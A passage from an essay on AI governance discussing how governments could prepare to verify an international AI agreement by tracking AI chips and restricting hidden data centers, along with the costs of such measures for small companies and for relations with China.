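Governments can prepare to check compliance with an agreement before they have one. Barnett recommends finding existing stockpiles of chips, requiring new chips to report their location, keeping chipmaking equipment in few countries and paying for research on monitoring. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that if the major powers began tracking every AI chip tomorrow, secret data centers would become much less likely. It also raises the idea of a ban on putting data centers in bunkers or on submarines, which would be easy to write and would keep later inspections possible.

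This work should reduce the cost of monitoring, which matters a great deal in Gan's model. It would also reduce what a country is likely to gain by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first country to break it the smallest advantage. If governments already knew where most chips were, a country that broke the agreement would start with fewer hidden chips.

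Some of these measures have the same faults as a hurried treaty. Barnett would restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent computing from large data centers instead. That would make chips easier to track but also make small companies depend on the cloud providers, several of which build or fund leading models. Governments could reduce the harm by requiring those providers to rent to everyone on the same terms.

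Tracking could also alarm the country whose chips it covers. China would suspect, correctly for now, that an American location system was meant to enforce export controls. The United States could make the system more acceptable by tracking its own chips in the same way and sharing the results, but it would have to do so before it knew whether China would sign an agreement.
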